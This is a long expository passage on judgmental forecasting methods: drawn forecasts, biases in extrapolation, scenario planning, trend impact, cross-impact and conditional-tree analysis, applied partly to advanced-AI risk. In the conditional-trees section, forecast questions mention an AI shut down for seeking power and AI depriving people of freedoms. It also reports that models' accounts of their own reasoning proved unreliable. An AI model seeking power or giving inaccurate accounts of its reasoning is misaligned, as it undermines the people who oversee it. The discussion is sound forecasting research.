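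The researchers scored the forecasts with a penalty for wide ranges and for outcomes outside them. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's penalty for cases was 11% lower than that of a combination of other teams' models, but its penalty for deaths was 26% higher. The crowd's ranges for cases were far too narrow because people barely widened them for later weeks. Its 90% ranges contained only 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, an older experiment with 350 business students, found a related fault in how students set their ranges, which they adjusted too little for how random a series was.

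This method records what each person believes about each week. In Epicast, this could only be guessed from how much people disagreed. But the answers are marginal distributions, so like a fan chart, they don't show how one week's value depends on another's. Someone who is sure there will be a sharp peak but unsure which week it will come can't express this.

In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) added a different method for a 13-week contest in the summer of 2021. The 90 participants could forecast cases and deaths directly, as before, or forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. A model then calculated cases and deaths from that number, allowing for the delays between infection, test and death.

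Forecasters can express a peak more easily by using the reproduction number. Suppose there are 1,000 new cases now and each round of infection takes a week. If a forecaster lowers the number steadily from 1.3 to 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, the model gives 1,300 cases, then 1,430, 1,287 and 901, so a straight line in the reproduction number produces a peak in cases. If the forecaster holds the number at 1.3, cases grow exponentially to 2,856 after four weeks, and the forecaster doesn't have to imagine the curve.

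The table gives the penalties for forecasts made two weeks ahead, relative to those for a combination of models submitted to a European forecasting project. Lower is better, and 1 means the same penalty as the combined models.

| What was forecast, and how errors counted | Direct forecast | Through the reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, absolute errors | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Cases, proportional errors | 0.96 | 0.93 |
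| Deaths, absolute errors | 0.89 | 2.10 |
| Deaths, proportional errors | 0.99 | 1.98 |

Which method forecasts cases better depends on how errors are scored. Every method overshot the July 2021 peak, and forecasts derived from the reproduction number tended to be the highest. Scoring by absolute error penalises this overshoot heavily because case numbers were largest then.

The reproduction number did much worse for deaths, partly because of the study's design. Participants could preview the cases their forecast implied, but not the deaths. They also could not change the share of cases that ended in death. The model estimated that share from the previous four weeks and held it constant, even though vaccination and a new variant were changing it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people can forecast contagion. The whole comparison is also small, covering 13 weekly rounds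 in which most participants submitted only once. The researchers themselves supplied 22% of the forecasts.

Even here, participants gave a separate distribution for each week's reproduction number rather than a complete path, so Bosse and colleagues had to link the weeks. They drew 1,000 values for each week, sorted them and joined values of the same rank, highest to highest and so on. These paths never cross, like the smooth birth-rate paths in the early population forecasts. If growth is 10% faster than expected in the first week, it stays unexpectedly fast, and four weeks at 10% above expectation leave 46% more cases. The researchers think the lack of paths from the participants probably made the forecasts worse. Participants could have provided them by drawing a few curves for the reproduction number.

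### How people extend a line

Psychologists have studied for decades how people continue a series on a graph, and several of the errors they have found affect drawn forecasts.

People usually damp trends, continuing a rise or fall less steeply than the data suggest. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2017) describes a common explanation, which is that people start from the average of recent values and don't adjust far enough. Damping isn't always a mistake, since epidemics run out of people to infect and fast-growing markets fill up. A forecaster who draws a slowing rise may have such a limit in mind or may just have stayed too close to the last few points.

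The error is much larger for exponential growth. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, by Wagenaar and Timmers, summarises experiments that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975. People saw series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Their answers fitted a simple model in which they correctly multiplied by a constant factor, but used one that was far too small. If the true factor is eᵇ, they used roughly e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. With β at 0.2, the factor for this series is 1.22. Four steps after 148, the true value is about 8,100, but someone using that factor would answer about 330.

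In one study, people forecast growth less accurately when they had more data. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 students the same growth curves as three, five or seven numbers, and forecasts were about three times as high with three numbers as with seven. The researchers had predicted this, on the theory that people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more numbers. This suggests that a daily chart of a growing danger may produce lower forecasts than a monthly one.

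People still underestimate exponential growth when they draw it. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend scatterplots, either by pointing to a position or by giving a number. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth whichever way they answered. People do considerably better when the series is falling, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. It may therefore help to ask about the inverse quantity, such as days between attacks instead of attacks per day.

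People make a different error with cycles. *Order effects in judgmental forecasting* (Theocharis and Harvey, 2015) reports an experiment in which 120 students saw graphs of 35 points and clicked where they expected the next five to fall. One graph showed a regular cycle repeating about three times, and its next five points would rise to a peak and then drop. Some students had to place the furthest point first. Most of them then filled the gap with a nearly straight line, so their forecasts largely missed the peak even though they had just seen several like it.

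Placing the furthest point first reduced damping and made forecasts more accurate for every series that contained a pattern, and it took only a few seconds longer. People who click from left to right start each forecast from the last one, so their errors build up, and fixing the end point first limits this buildup. For a risk that may peak, it would probably be better to ask for the peak's date and height first, then the end point, and then the line through them.

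### Is a drawn wiggle a forecast?

People who continue a jagged line usually draw another jagged line. Theocharis and Harvey review experiments in which people added random movement to their forecasts and added more when the past data were noisier. Harvey has suggested that people do this, deliberately or not, so that the continuation looks like the rest of the series.

A smooth curve is appropriate when people are drawing the best forecast for each date, because nobody can know which way the next random movement will go. A drawing meant for a path ensemble should include random ups and downs, because real paths have them. People therefore need to be told whether to draw the most likely value for each month or one future that could really happen.

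A forecaster who draws one peak in March and another in November might expect trouble in those months, believe in an eight-month cycle without knowing its timing, or be imitating the ups and downs of past data. Asking the same person to draw several possible futures would help distinguish these explanations. If the peaks stay in March and November, the person is forecasting dates. If they move but remain eight months apart, the person believes in a cycle. If both the dates and the spacing change, the person is probably imitating past data.

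A copying task could show how much the small bumps in a drawn forecast come from drawing habits. In *Visual Stenography* (2025), 20 engineering students redrew nine line charts with different amounts of noise, without knowing what the data were about. A forecaster could copy similar charts before drawing the forecast. If the copies contain small bumps that aren't in the originals, bumps of that size in the forecast deserve little weight.

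Reimers and Harvey (2011), in *Sensitivity to autocorrelation in judgmental time series forecasting*, found that the series people had seen earlier affected their later forecasts. An Epicast volunteer who had just drawn a single winter peak for ten regions may have been inclined to draw another for the eleventh.

A spike in a drawn curve may even be an accident of how someone moved the mouse. *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data* (2023) describes a study in which people drew trends and extensions on COVID-19 charts. The program allowed lines to move only forwards in time, so when people moved the mouse backwards, the line jumped up or down while hardly advancing. An analyst who later searched these drawings for sudden changes would find some that nobody intended. A drawing tool should therefore show people their finished curve and let them correct it.

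### Sketches without numbers

Sometimes people know the shape of the curve they expect but would be guessing at the numbers. For this, system dynamics, a field that studies how feedback produces growth, decline and cycles, uses the behaviour-over-time graph. Participants put time on one axis and a quantity such as "attacks" or "public trust" on the other, with only a rough scale. They mark today, sketch the past and extend the line into the future, sometimes drawing one version they hope for and one they fear.

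The group then compares sketches and discusses what could produce each shape. A curve steepens when growth feeds on itself and levels off when it nears a limit. A correction that arrives late can produce a cycle. For example, a company may hire security staff after a bad year and let them go after two quiet ones, which makes another bad year more likely. A participant who can describe such a mechanism has a reason for drawing waves, and the length of the delay suggests their period.

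The discussion can also catch a common error. People tend to give the curve of an accumulating quantity the same shape as the curve of its inflow. If a hospital's daily admissions fall from 100 to 90 while 80 patients a day go home, the number of occupied beds is still rising, and it will peak only when admissions fall to the level of discharges.

These sketches contain no probabilities, and a curve that rises and then falls could mean a peak next month or in ten years. They are most useful before a numerical exercise, for finding out which shapes its questions need to allow for.

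Researchers are now asking language models for similar descriptions. In *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), a model describes the future path of a series in words, and an automated judge rates how well the description matches the true shape on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge looks at direction, turning points, jaggedness, spikes, plateaus and oscillation. It ignores exact dates and sizes, which are scored separately, so a model can get credit for predicting a spike even if its numbers are wrong.

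*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses language-model agents to revise a finished statistical forecast, much as company planners adjust sales forecasts for promotions or special events. Planners can introduce bias or overreact, and they sometimes leave no record of their reasons. The agents can make only certain kinds of change and must support each one with evidence. The same rule would suit human forecasters, because someone who has to write down the cause of a peak they add to a baseline curve is less likely to be copying old noise.

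## What do scenarios add, and should they carry probabilities?

Scenario writers start with causes and work out what curve they would produce, rather than adding causes to a finished curve. Herman Kahn, a strategist who developed the method at the research organisation RAND in the 1950s, later described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points. Each scenario was meant to show how a situation could come about step by step, and what the people involved could do at each step to prevent it or help it along.

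### Two uncertainties and four boxes

Scenario writers usually pick the two most important uncertainties, give each two possible outcomes and write a story for each of the four combinations. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes an early trial at Shell's French branch, where he worked. The two uncertainties were whether natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open its oil market or keep favouring its own companies.

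Wack found that the four boxes didn't help with decisions, because they led to obvious strategies that contradicted each other. Shell's top managers also found a later set of four worldwide scenarios unhelpful for making decisions. They were used to risk, and often had to decide whether to spend $50 million on exploration. But they could judge drilling risks using geological theories and comparable sites, whereas the scenarios gave them raw uncertainty and no basis for judging it.

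The grid also shows little about timing. Each box describes where things end up, so the same box could cover gas becoming plentiful at once or after ten years of shortage. Adding more uncertainties doesn't fix this, and the grid soon becomes unmanageable, since four uncertainties already make sixteen boxes.

### Working out what the producers would do

Wack's team then tried to separate what was still uncertain from what was already bound to happen. Wack gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which lets anyone who knows about it forecast a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later.

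For oil, the team asked what each exporting country would want. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but could not usefully spend all the money they would bring in. Suppose a government can make good use of $20 million a day. At $2 a barrel it has to sell 10 million barrels a day, but at $10 only 2 million. A higher price therefore gives it a reason to pump less, which pushes the price up further. Iran's reserves were expected to grow for about five years and then shrink, and its interest would then switch from selling more oil to charging more for it.

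Scenarios can describe how one event leads to another, which percentiles for each year can't. A fan chart of oil prices can be wide enough to include a jump, but it doesn't show that the jump would cut supply, or that a country's policy would reverse once its reserves began to fall. The fan can also be too narrow. Wack reproduces a large oil company's 1978 forecast of world demand, whose entire range for 1984 was far above actual demand.

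Shell's planners foresaw the disruption much better than its date. Their 1972 scenarios put it in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973. By then the planners had begun to treat the date as unknown. They compared Shell's plans with two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, to see how much the company would regret having prepared too soon. They also simulated the shock before, during and after an ordinary economic downturn. The order affected the results, and the exercise led Shell to prepare for a much deeper slump than it would otherwise have expected.

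Shell's success made scenario planning famous, but it is one case, and Wack's account of it describes his own work. By that account, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios before the oil embargo. The magazine strategy+business credits the energy-crisis scenarios with helping Shell overtake most of its rivals, but adds that the company often ignored its scenarios' warnings and made some very expensive investments that failed in the 1970s and 1980s.

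### Asking for the shape of a shock

A story about a coming shock may leave its size and length vague. Trend impact analysis, a method from the late 1970s, asks experts for them directly. The analyst extends the past trend as a smooth baseline, and the experts list events that could push the quantity away from it. For each event they estimate:

- the probability that it will have happened by each of several dates
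- the delay before it has any effect
- when its effect will be greatest, and how large it will be then
- when the effect will settle down, and how much of it will last

For example, a company might face 200 cyberattacks a month and expect that number to stay the same. The experts think that if a powerful hacking tool leaked, attacks would start to rise one month later. Three months after the leak, there would be an extra 300 attacks a month, and after nine months the increase would settle at 60 a month. The analyst joins these points with straight lines.

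| Months after the leak | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that month | 200 | 200 | 350 | 500 | 420 | 340 | 260 | 260 |

The experts also give the leak a 5% chance of happening in each of the next twelve months, or 60% in total. In each run of a simulation, the computer draws whether and when the leak happens, then adds the spike from that month on. In 40% of runs attacks stay at 200, and in the other 60% they climb to 500 and fall back.

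Analysts traditionally multiply each effect by its probability and add the results to the baseline. Here that gives a low peak of about 280 attacks a month. A company with enough staff for 280 would be overstretched for seven months in every run with a leak, so the analyst should keep the runs separate, as with the simulated epidemics.

The basic method also gives each event a single size. *An enhanced approach for Trend Impact Analysis* lets each event have different degrees of severity. If the leak is equally likely to add 100 or 500 attacks at its peak, the average increase is still 300, but the chance of a month with more than 600 attacks rises from zero to 30%.

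Experts need to supply only five or six numbers per event, which most would find easier than supplying a correlation. However, the forecast accounts only for listed events, so it misses any that nobody thought of, as well as waves that arise from feedback without an event to trigger them.

### Events that change each other's odds

Events on the list may also affect each other. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes a technique for estimating these effects, which Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in 1966. Experts give each event a probability, then estimate what that probability would become if each of the other events happened, taken one at a time.

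The experts' probabilities have to be consistent with each other. If event N has a 50% chance and event M a 60% chance, both must happen in at least 10 of every 100 possible futures, so the probability of N if M happens is at least 10/60, or 17%, and at most 50/60, or 83%. Experts who answer 5% have to revise at least one of their three estimates, and Gordon regards what they learn from this as one of the main benefits of the method.

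A computer then picks an event at random, uses its current probability to simulate whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. It continues until it has simulated every event. Repeating the whole process thousands of times shows which events tend to occur together.

Answers can stay within the limits and still contradict each other. In Gordon's sample table, event 1 has a 25% chance and event 2 a 40% chance. If event 2 happens, the chance of event 1 rises to 60%, so both happen in 24% of futures. If event 1 happens, the chance of event 2 rises to 50%, so both happen in only 12.5%. As ordinary conditional probabilities, these can't both be right. They might both make sense as the effect of an earlier event on a later one, but then the order matters, and the basic method chooses the order at random. Some later versions split the period into intervals and use separate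 estimates for each one. That gives the events rough dates but requires many more estimates, and 40 events already require 1,560 conditional probabilities.

### The case for leaving probabilities out

Trend impact and cross-impact analysis require probabilities, but many scenario planners refuse to provide any. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a way to cope with uncertainty "without trying to predict the future". Harvard Business Review (2013) describes Shell's practice in much the same way. According to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND go further and reject the question "What will the future bring?" as unanswerable.

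One reason not to give scenarios probabilities is that nobody has a good basis for the numbers when the situation is new. Another is that if one scenario has a probability of 60%, managers may plan for that one and forget the others, which brings back the single forecast that scenarios were supposed to replace.

Chermack and colleagues summarise a case that illustrates the second worry. In 2005 the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team wrote three scenarios that allowed for new commercial and foreign space capabilities. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios in 2006, and many did so because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. (SpaceX flew NASA astronauts to the space station in 2020.) If the team had asked these leaders for probabilities, the answers would probably have been very low and given the team a good reason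 to stop. Instead, the discussion continued, and the idea of NASA as an "integrator" of commercial and international partners eventually led to new alliances.

There is also some experimental evidence that presenting uncertainty as scenarios changes decisions. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool to explore a large set of options. One version of the tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios and the other as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group significantly more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

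### What protection is worth

It is harder to say whether the scenario group chose better. Suppose a cautious fishing plan earns 60 whatever happens, while a bold one earns 100 in most futures and nothing if the stock collapses. On average, the bold plan earns more if the chance of collapse is below 40%. A fishing community that can't survive a year without income may still prefer the cautious plan if that chance is 10%, but probably not if it is one in a million. Paying more attention to the worst case helps people who would otherwise have ignored it, but makes people who were already weighing it correctly too cautious.

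When scenarios come without probabilities, readers can still supply their own. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* reports Wack's warning that managers given one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario will "split the difference". In effect, they treat the two as equally likely and plan for a middle path that may be less plausible than either. Wack advised using three scenarios, two describing different worlds and a third based on existing thinking, to show how fragile that thinking was.

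Wack also used probabilities to dismiss a scenario. Many Shell managers expected oil supply to keep up with demand. His team described that future and named it "three miracles" after the unlikely things it required. One was that every oil region would yield very large finds. Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30% chance of this, but thought it very unlikely in all of them at once. If there were three regions and the finds were independent, the chance would be 2.7%. If one advance in drilling would open up all three, it could be as high as 30%. The argument that persuaded Shell's managers therefore depended on a joint probability, and on the judgement that very large finds in one region do little to change the chance of such finds in the next.

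It is also hard to hold anyone accountable for a scenario that has no probability. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies published. The companies' temperature assumptions and data varied so much that investors could hardly compare the scenarios, and a company could choose one that suited it. Most companies gave little detail on how the scenarios had influenced their strategy.

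### Why a detailed story seems likely

Detail makes it hard to assign a probability to a scenario, because each added detail can only lower the probability but often makes the story more convincing. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a probability of about 11%.

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed with professional forecasters that a detailed scenario can seem more likely than a broader event that includes it. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet the typical estimate was 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second. The invasion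 gave people a reason for the break that they had not thought of themselves.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to consider scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. When they split the possibilities into more detailed versions and judged each one, their probabilities added up to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this error, perhaps because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

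Scaling the numbers back to 100% doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an expert gives a country a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. The expert then considers four ways in which it might break up and gives each 10%. The total is now 120%, and after rescaling the chance of a break-up is 33%, though the expert has learned nothing new about the country. Someone who writes four stories about disaster and one about normality will get the same effect. (It isn't always an error, since the stories may remind the expert of a real danger, but then the expert should be able to say which one.)

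It makes more sense to assign probabilities to broad groups of futures than to individual stories. "The oil price at least doubles before 1976" covers every way that could happen, and this outcome and its opposite together cover all possible futures. A story can then illustrate one way the price could double without needing its own probability. The Bank of England could have accompanied its April 2026 scenarios with a probability that inflation would peak above 6%.

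### From stories to questions

In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with probability forecasting. Planners first write scenarios, then look for early developments that would be more likely in one scenario than in another, and turn these into clusters of questions with deadlines. Forecasters answer the questions with probabilities, which show the scenario the world seems to be moving towards.

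Shell's planners could have used a short-term question to update the probabilities of their scenarios in 1972. Suppose they thought an oil crisis and a muddle-through were equally likely, and asked whether a large Gulf producer would cap its output within a year. If they gave a cap a 60% chance in the crisis scenario and a 20% chance in the other, a cap would raise the probability of a crisis from 50% to 75%, and a year without one would lower it to 33%. A question whose answer was equally likely in both scenarios wouldn't change these probabilities.

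Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus have turned the idea into a procedure called integrated strategic forecasting (2026). A team agrees on the topic, writes scenarios, and identifies the forces behind each one and the signals that would show those forces at work. It turns the signals into forecasting questions and keeps the ones whose answers would matter most for the decision. Forecasters update their probabilities as news arrives, and the team feeds these back into the scenarios, which it has reason to rewrite if an answer is surprising. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, likewise want intelligence analysts to use forecasts alongside scenario planning rather than in place of it.

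Forecasting questions are a limited test of a scenario because the ones that can be scored within a year or so mostly cover its first steps. A cap on Gulf output in 1973 would have been good evidence that prices were about to rise, but poor evidence about whether they would stay high for two years or twelve. To judge that, the planners would still have had to estimate how quickly consumers would cut their fuel use and new oil fields would open.

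### Scenarios for advanced AI

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, but that too few forecasts could yet be checked against outcomes to show which method to trust. Language models drafted most of the text, and the RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it.

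Wording also makes a big difference. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should use such forecasts to build scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and could do the same for the early arrival of very capable AI. The review also recommends setting triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research, and forecasting how the future would change under different policies. This is good advice for deciding which plans to write, because writing a plan takes little effort. But a government choosing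 between two expensive safeguards will still need some idea of how likely each scenario is.

RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents eight AI scenarios, including a "Cold War 2" in which decentralised development strengthens rivals of the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants had to respond to an AI scenario. Those who thought that whoever built the AI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Although the scenario gave no probabilities, the exercise showed which belief participants disagreed about.

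The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, combines a story with dated forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The story, told month by month at first, describes how AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. It has two endings, depending on whether the leading company slows down. Separate documents give probability distributions for the main milestones. Some of the authors' median dates were later than 2027. The story followed a path they found especially plausible, so readers who took the title as the group's central forecast were misled.

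The dates did make it possible to check the story. Early in 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and found that progress on the measures it could quantify was about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, a milestone two years into the story would take about three years to reach. But in the story, progress speeds up once AI does the research, and a slow first year is only weak evidence about whether or when that will happen.

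By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts assigned probabilities to three short descriptions of the world in 2030. On average, the experts gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, in which AI is a widely useful assistant but does not transform society. That leaves 49% for moderate progress.

These figures are the experts' forecasts of what share of the panel would pick each description in 2030 as the closest match, although people have quoted them as probabilities. An expert who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will. A critic objected that even the "slow" description includes impressive abilities, which might push people towards the faster options. A defender of the survey replied that a large effect of this kind should have made these forecasts inconsistent with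 the experts' answers to more specific questions, and saw no such inconsistency.

Even if the three numbers were true probabilities, they would describe only the state of AI in 2030, so a government couldn't tell from them whether to expect steady progress or a late jump with little warning.

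## How do conditional trees turn a branching future into questions?

A conditional tree is a branching set of forecast questions in which later probabilities depend on earlier answers. Like a scenario, it describes how one event leads to another, but each step has a date and a probability, and the branches together cover every combination of answers.

### A small tree with dates

Suppose forecasters see a 40% chance of a serious AI incident by the end of 2028. They give governments a 60% chance of adopting strict rules by the end of 2030 if there is such an incident, and a 20% chance if there isn't. From 2031, they expect a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe with the rules and 1% without them.

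| Branch | Probability | Annual risk from 2031 | Risk over 2031–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, then rules | 24% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Incident, no rules | 16% | 1% | 9.6% |
| No incident, rules anyway | 12% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| No incident, no rules | 48% | 1% | 9.6% |

Each row is a path, and simulating 1,000 futures in these proportions gives a path ensemble. The rules arrive in 36% of futures, so the average hazard at the start of 2031 is 0.36 × 0.2% + 0.64 × 1%, or 0.71%. No branch has a hazard of 0.71%, as often happens with an average.

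The tree also shows in advance how news should change the forecast. The expected hazard for 2031 is 0.52% after an incident and 0.84% if 2028 ends without one. In this tree, an incident lowers the expected hazard for the 2030s because it makes the rules more likely.

The dates are still coarse. An incident "by the end of 2028" could happen in any year up to then, so anyone simulating the paths has to spread the incidents over the period or ask the forecasters for more detail.

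### Getting the questions from experts

Deciding which questions belong in the tree is harder. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute case study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts to find good ones. Their final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

One project, which ran between May 2022 and October 2023, included hour-long interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, the final question, then brainstormed events that could happen by an early date such as 2030. Each event had to be at least 10% likely and raise the interviewee's probability of extinction a lot. The interviewee picked the best event, estimated the probability of extinction if it happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. The interviewers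 had planned to use 2030, 2050 and 2070 for everyone, but began letting interviewees choose their own dates because these didn't suit people who expected fast progress.

Staff turned the results into 75 yes-or-no questions with precise conditions for each answer. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which helped the researchers shorten the list. They then spent about 20 minutes on each question that remained. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each. At the start, the average probability of extinction was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 17% among the experts.

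### Measuring how informative a question is

A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the forecaster's mind about the final question. A question may score poorly if it is about an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen, or about a likely event that would change the forecast little.

McCaslin and colleagues measure this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p, it is

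H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, and zero when the forecaster is certain. If U is extinction and c is the event in the question, the value of information is the average fall in entropy from learning the answer:

H(P(U)) − P(c) × H(P(U given c)) − (1 − P(c)) × H(P(U given not c)).

Dividing this by H(P(U)) gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove, on average.

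The highest-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic freedoms, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. By these estimates, extinction happens in 1,000 of a million futures. The loss of freedoms happens in 5,000, and 500 of those end in extinction. The other 500 extinctions are spread over the remaining 995,000 futures, so a "no" would lower the probability to 0.05%.

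The entropy is 0.0114 bits before the answer, 0.469 after a "yes" and 0.0062 after a "no". The average entropy after the answer is 0.005 × 0.469 + 0.995 × 0.0062, or about 0.0085 bits. The answer therefore removes 0.0029 bits on average, or 25% of the original uncertainty. Learning whether an event happened would remove only about 1% if the event had a 40% chance of happening and would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.15%.

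The other seven superforecasters thought a loss of freedoms was more likely, at 18% on average, but most would barely have changed their view of extinction. Their scores averaged about 0.5%, so the group's average of 3.55% came mostly from one person.

### Were the new questions better?

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and another public forecasting site, Manifold Markets. The table shows some of their average ratings.

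| Question | Source | Chance of "yes" | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6% | 6.34% |
| AI deprives many people of basic freedoms by 2030 | Interviews | 16% | 3.55% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI for seeking power by 2050 | Interviews | 38% | 1.59% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test by 2030 | Existing | 43% | 0.27% |
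| AI reaches human-level intelligence by 2040 | Existing | 53% | 0.14% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten existing ones. Among questions for 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the existing ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this was not significant (p = 0.10).

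The superforecaster with the extreme answer accounts for only part of the gap. If that person had rated the question about freedoms as the others did, the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%, still well above the 0.1% for the existing ones. A bigger problem is that people on forecasting sites choose questions because they are interesting, not to learn about extinction, so the study doesn't show that the interviews beat a simpler method with that aim, such as asking the staff to write questions.

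The experts found the questions for 2050 and 2070 much more informative (5.9% on average) than those for 2030 (0.63%). The answers they would learn most from may therefore come too late to help a government prepare. The superforecasters' averages hardly differed between the two periods.

McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on the rankings, since the groups were tiny and no difference between individual questions was significant. They also note that there is little evidence that people can forecast decades ahead or give accurate conditional probabilities. Many forecasters' first answers implied that extinction and an earlier event were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all, which is impossible. All the superforecasters were sceptical of AI risk and all the experts were worried about it, so the study can't separate the effect of those views from the effect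 of forecasting skill.

Several months after the main survey, seven superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four questions. By then, two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, perhaps because of events in AI or because the exercise made them think harder. On average, the seven estimated that the risk would be 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened and 0.3 times if none did.

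### What later work has found

The first questions won't be settled until 2030, so nobody yet knows whether people will change their minds as they predicted. In August 2024, the institute used Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) to give the public access to the final question, four of the most informative indicators, and the links between them.

The process was expensive, and researchers have since tested whether AI can write the questions. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Hickman, 2025) describes a small contest in 2023 in which people rated questions without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative than those written by people in the room.

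In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) used market prices instead of opinions. They gave eight AI models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked them to write, for each one, a related question that would be settled within a given 30-day period. They compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the related question was answered with its average price in the 24 hours after. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Choosing a moment at random would have scored 0.007 bits, and choosing the best moment in hindsight would have scored 0.129.

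The wording of a question greatly affected how far its answer moved the market price. For a market on whether stolen jewels would return to the Louvre, one model generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the arrests moved the price by 0.135 bits. Another model's question also required charges, which came four days later. Traders already expected them by then, so the price moved by only 0.002 bits. More capable models generally scored higher, so the latest ones may do better than those in the test.

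In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree on. The predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. For one basketball game, a model expected disagreement about free throws, but its forecasts differed on how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. The result is a warning against trusting a model's account of its own reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about building conditional trees, because forecasts can disagree about a trivial fact while agreeing on what would matter most.

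### Dangers that return

Like a first-passage time, a question about whether something will happen "by" a date doesn't capture what happens after the first occurrence. Once Japan's breach reports had passed 500 in a month, the answer would stay "yes" even if monthly reports fell and then jumped again in 2028.

The interviews had a similar limitation, because by default they followed one path of steadily increasing danger. A few of the resulting questions are about a path's shape, though. One is whether, within some five-year period before 2040, at least two AI incidents will each cause 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Another compares the damage from AI accidents in 2037–2040 with the worst three years since 2030, which would show whether the danger was still near its peak. Neither question was included in the longer survey.

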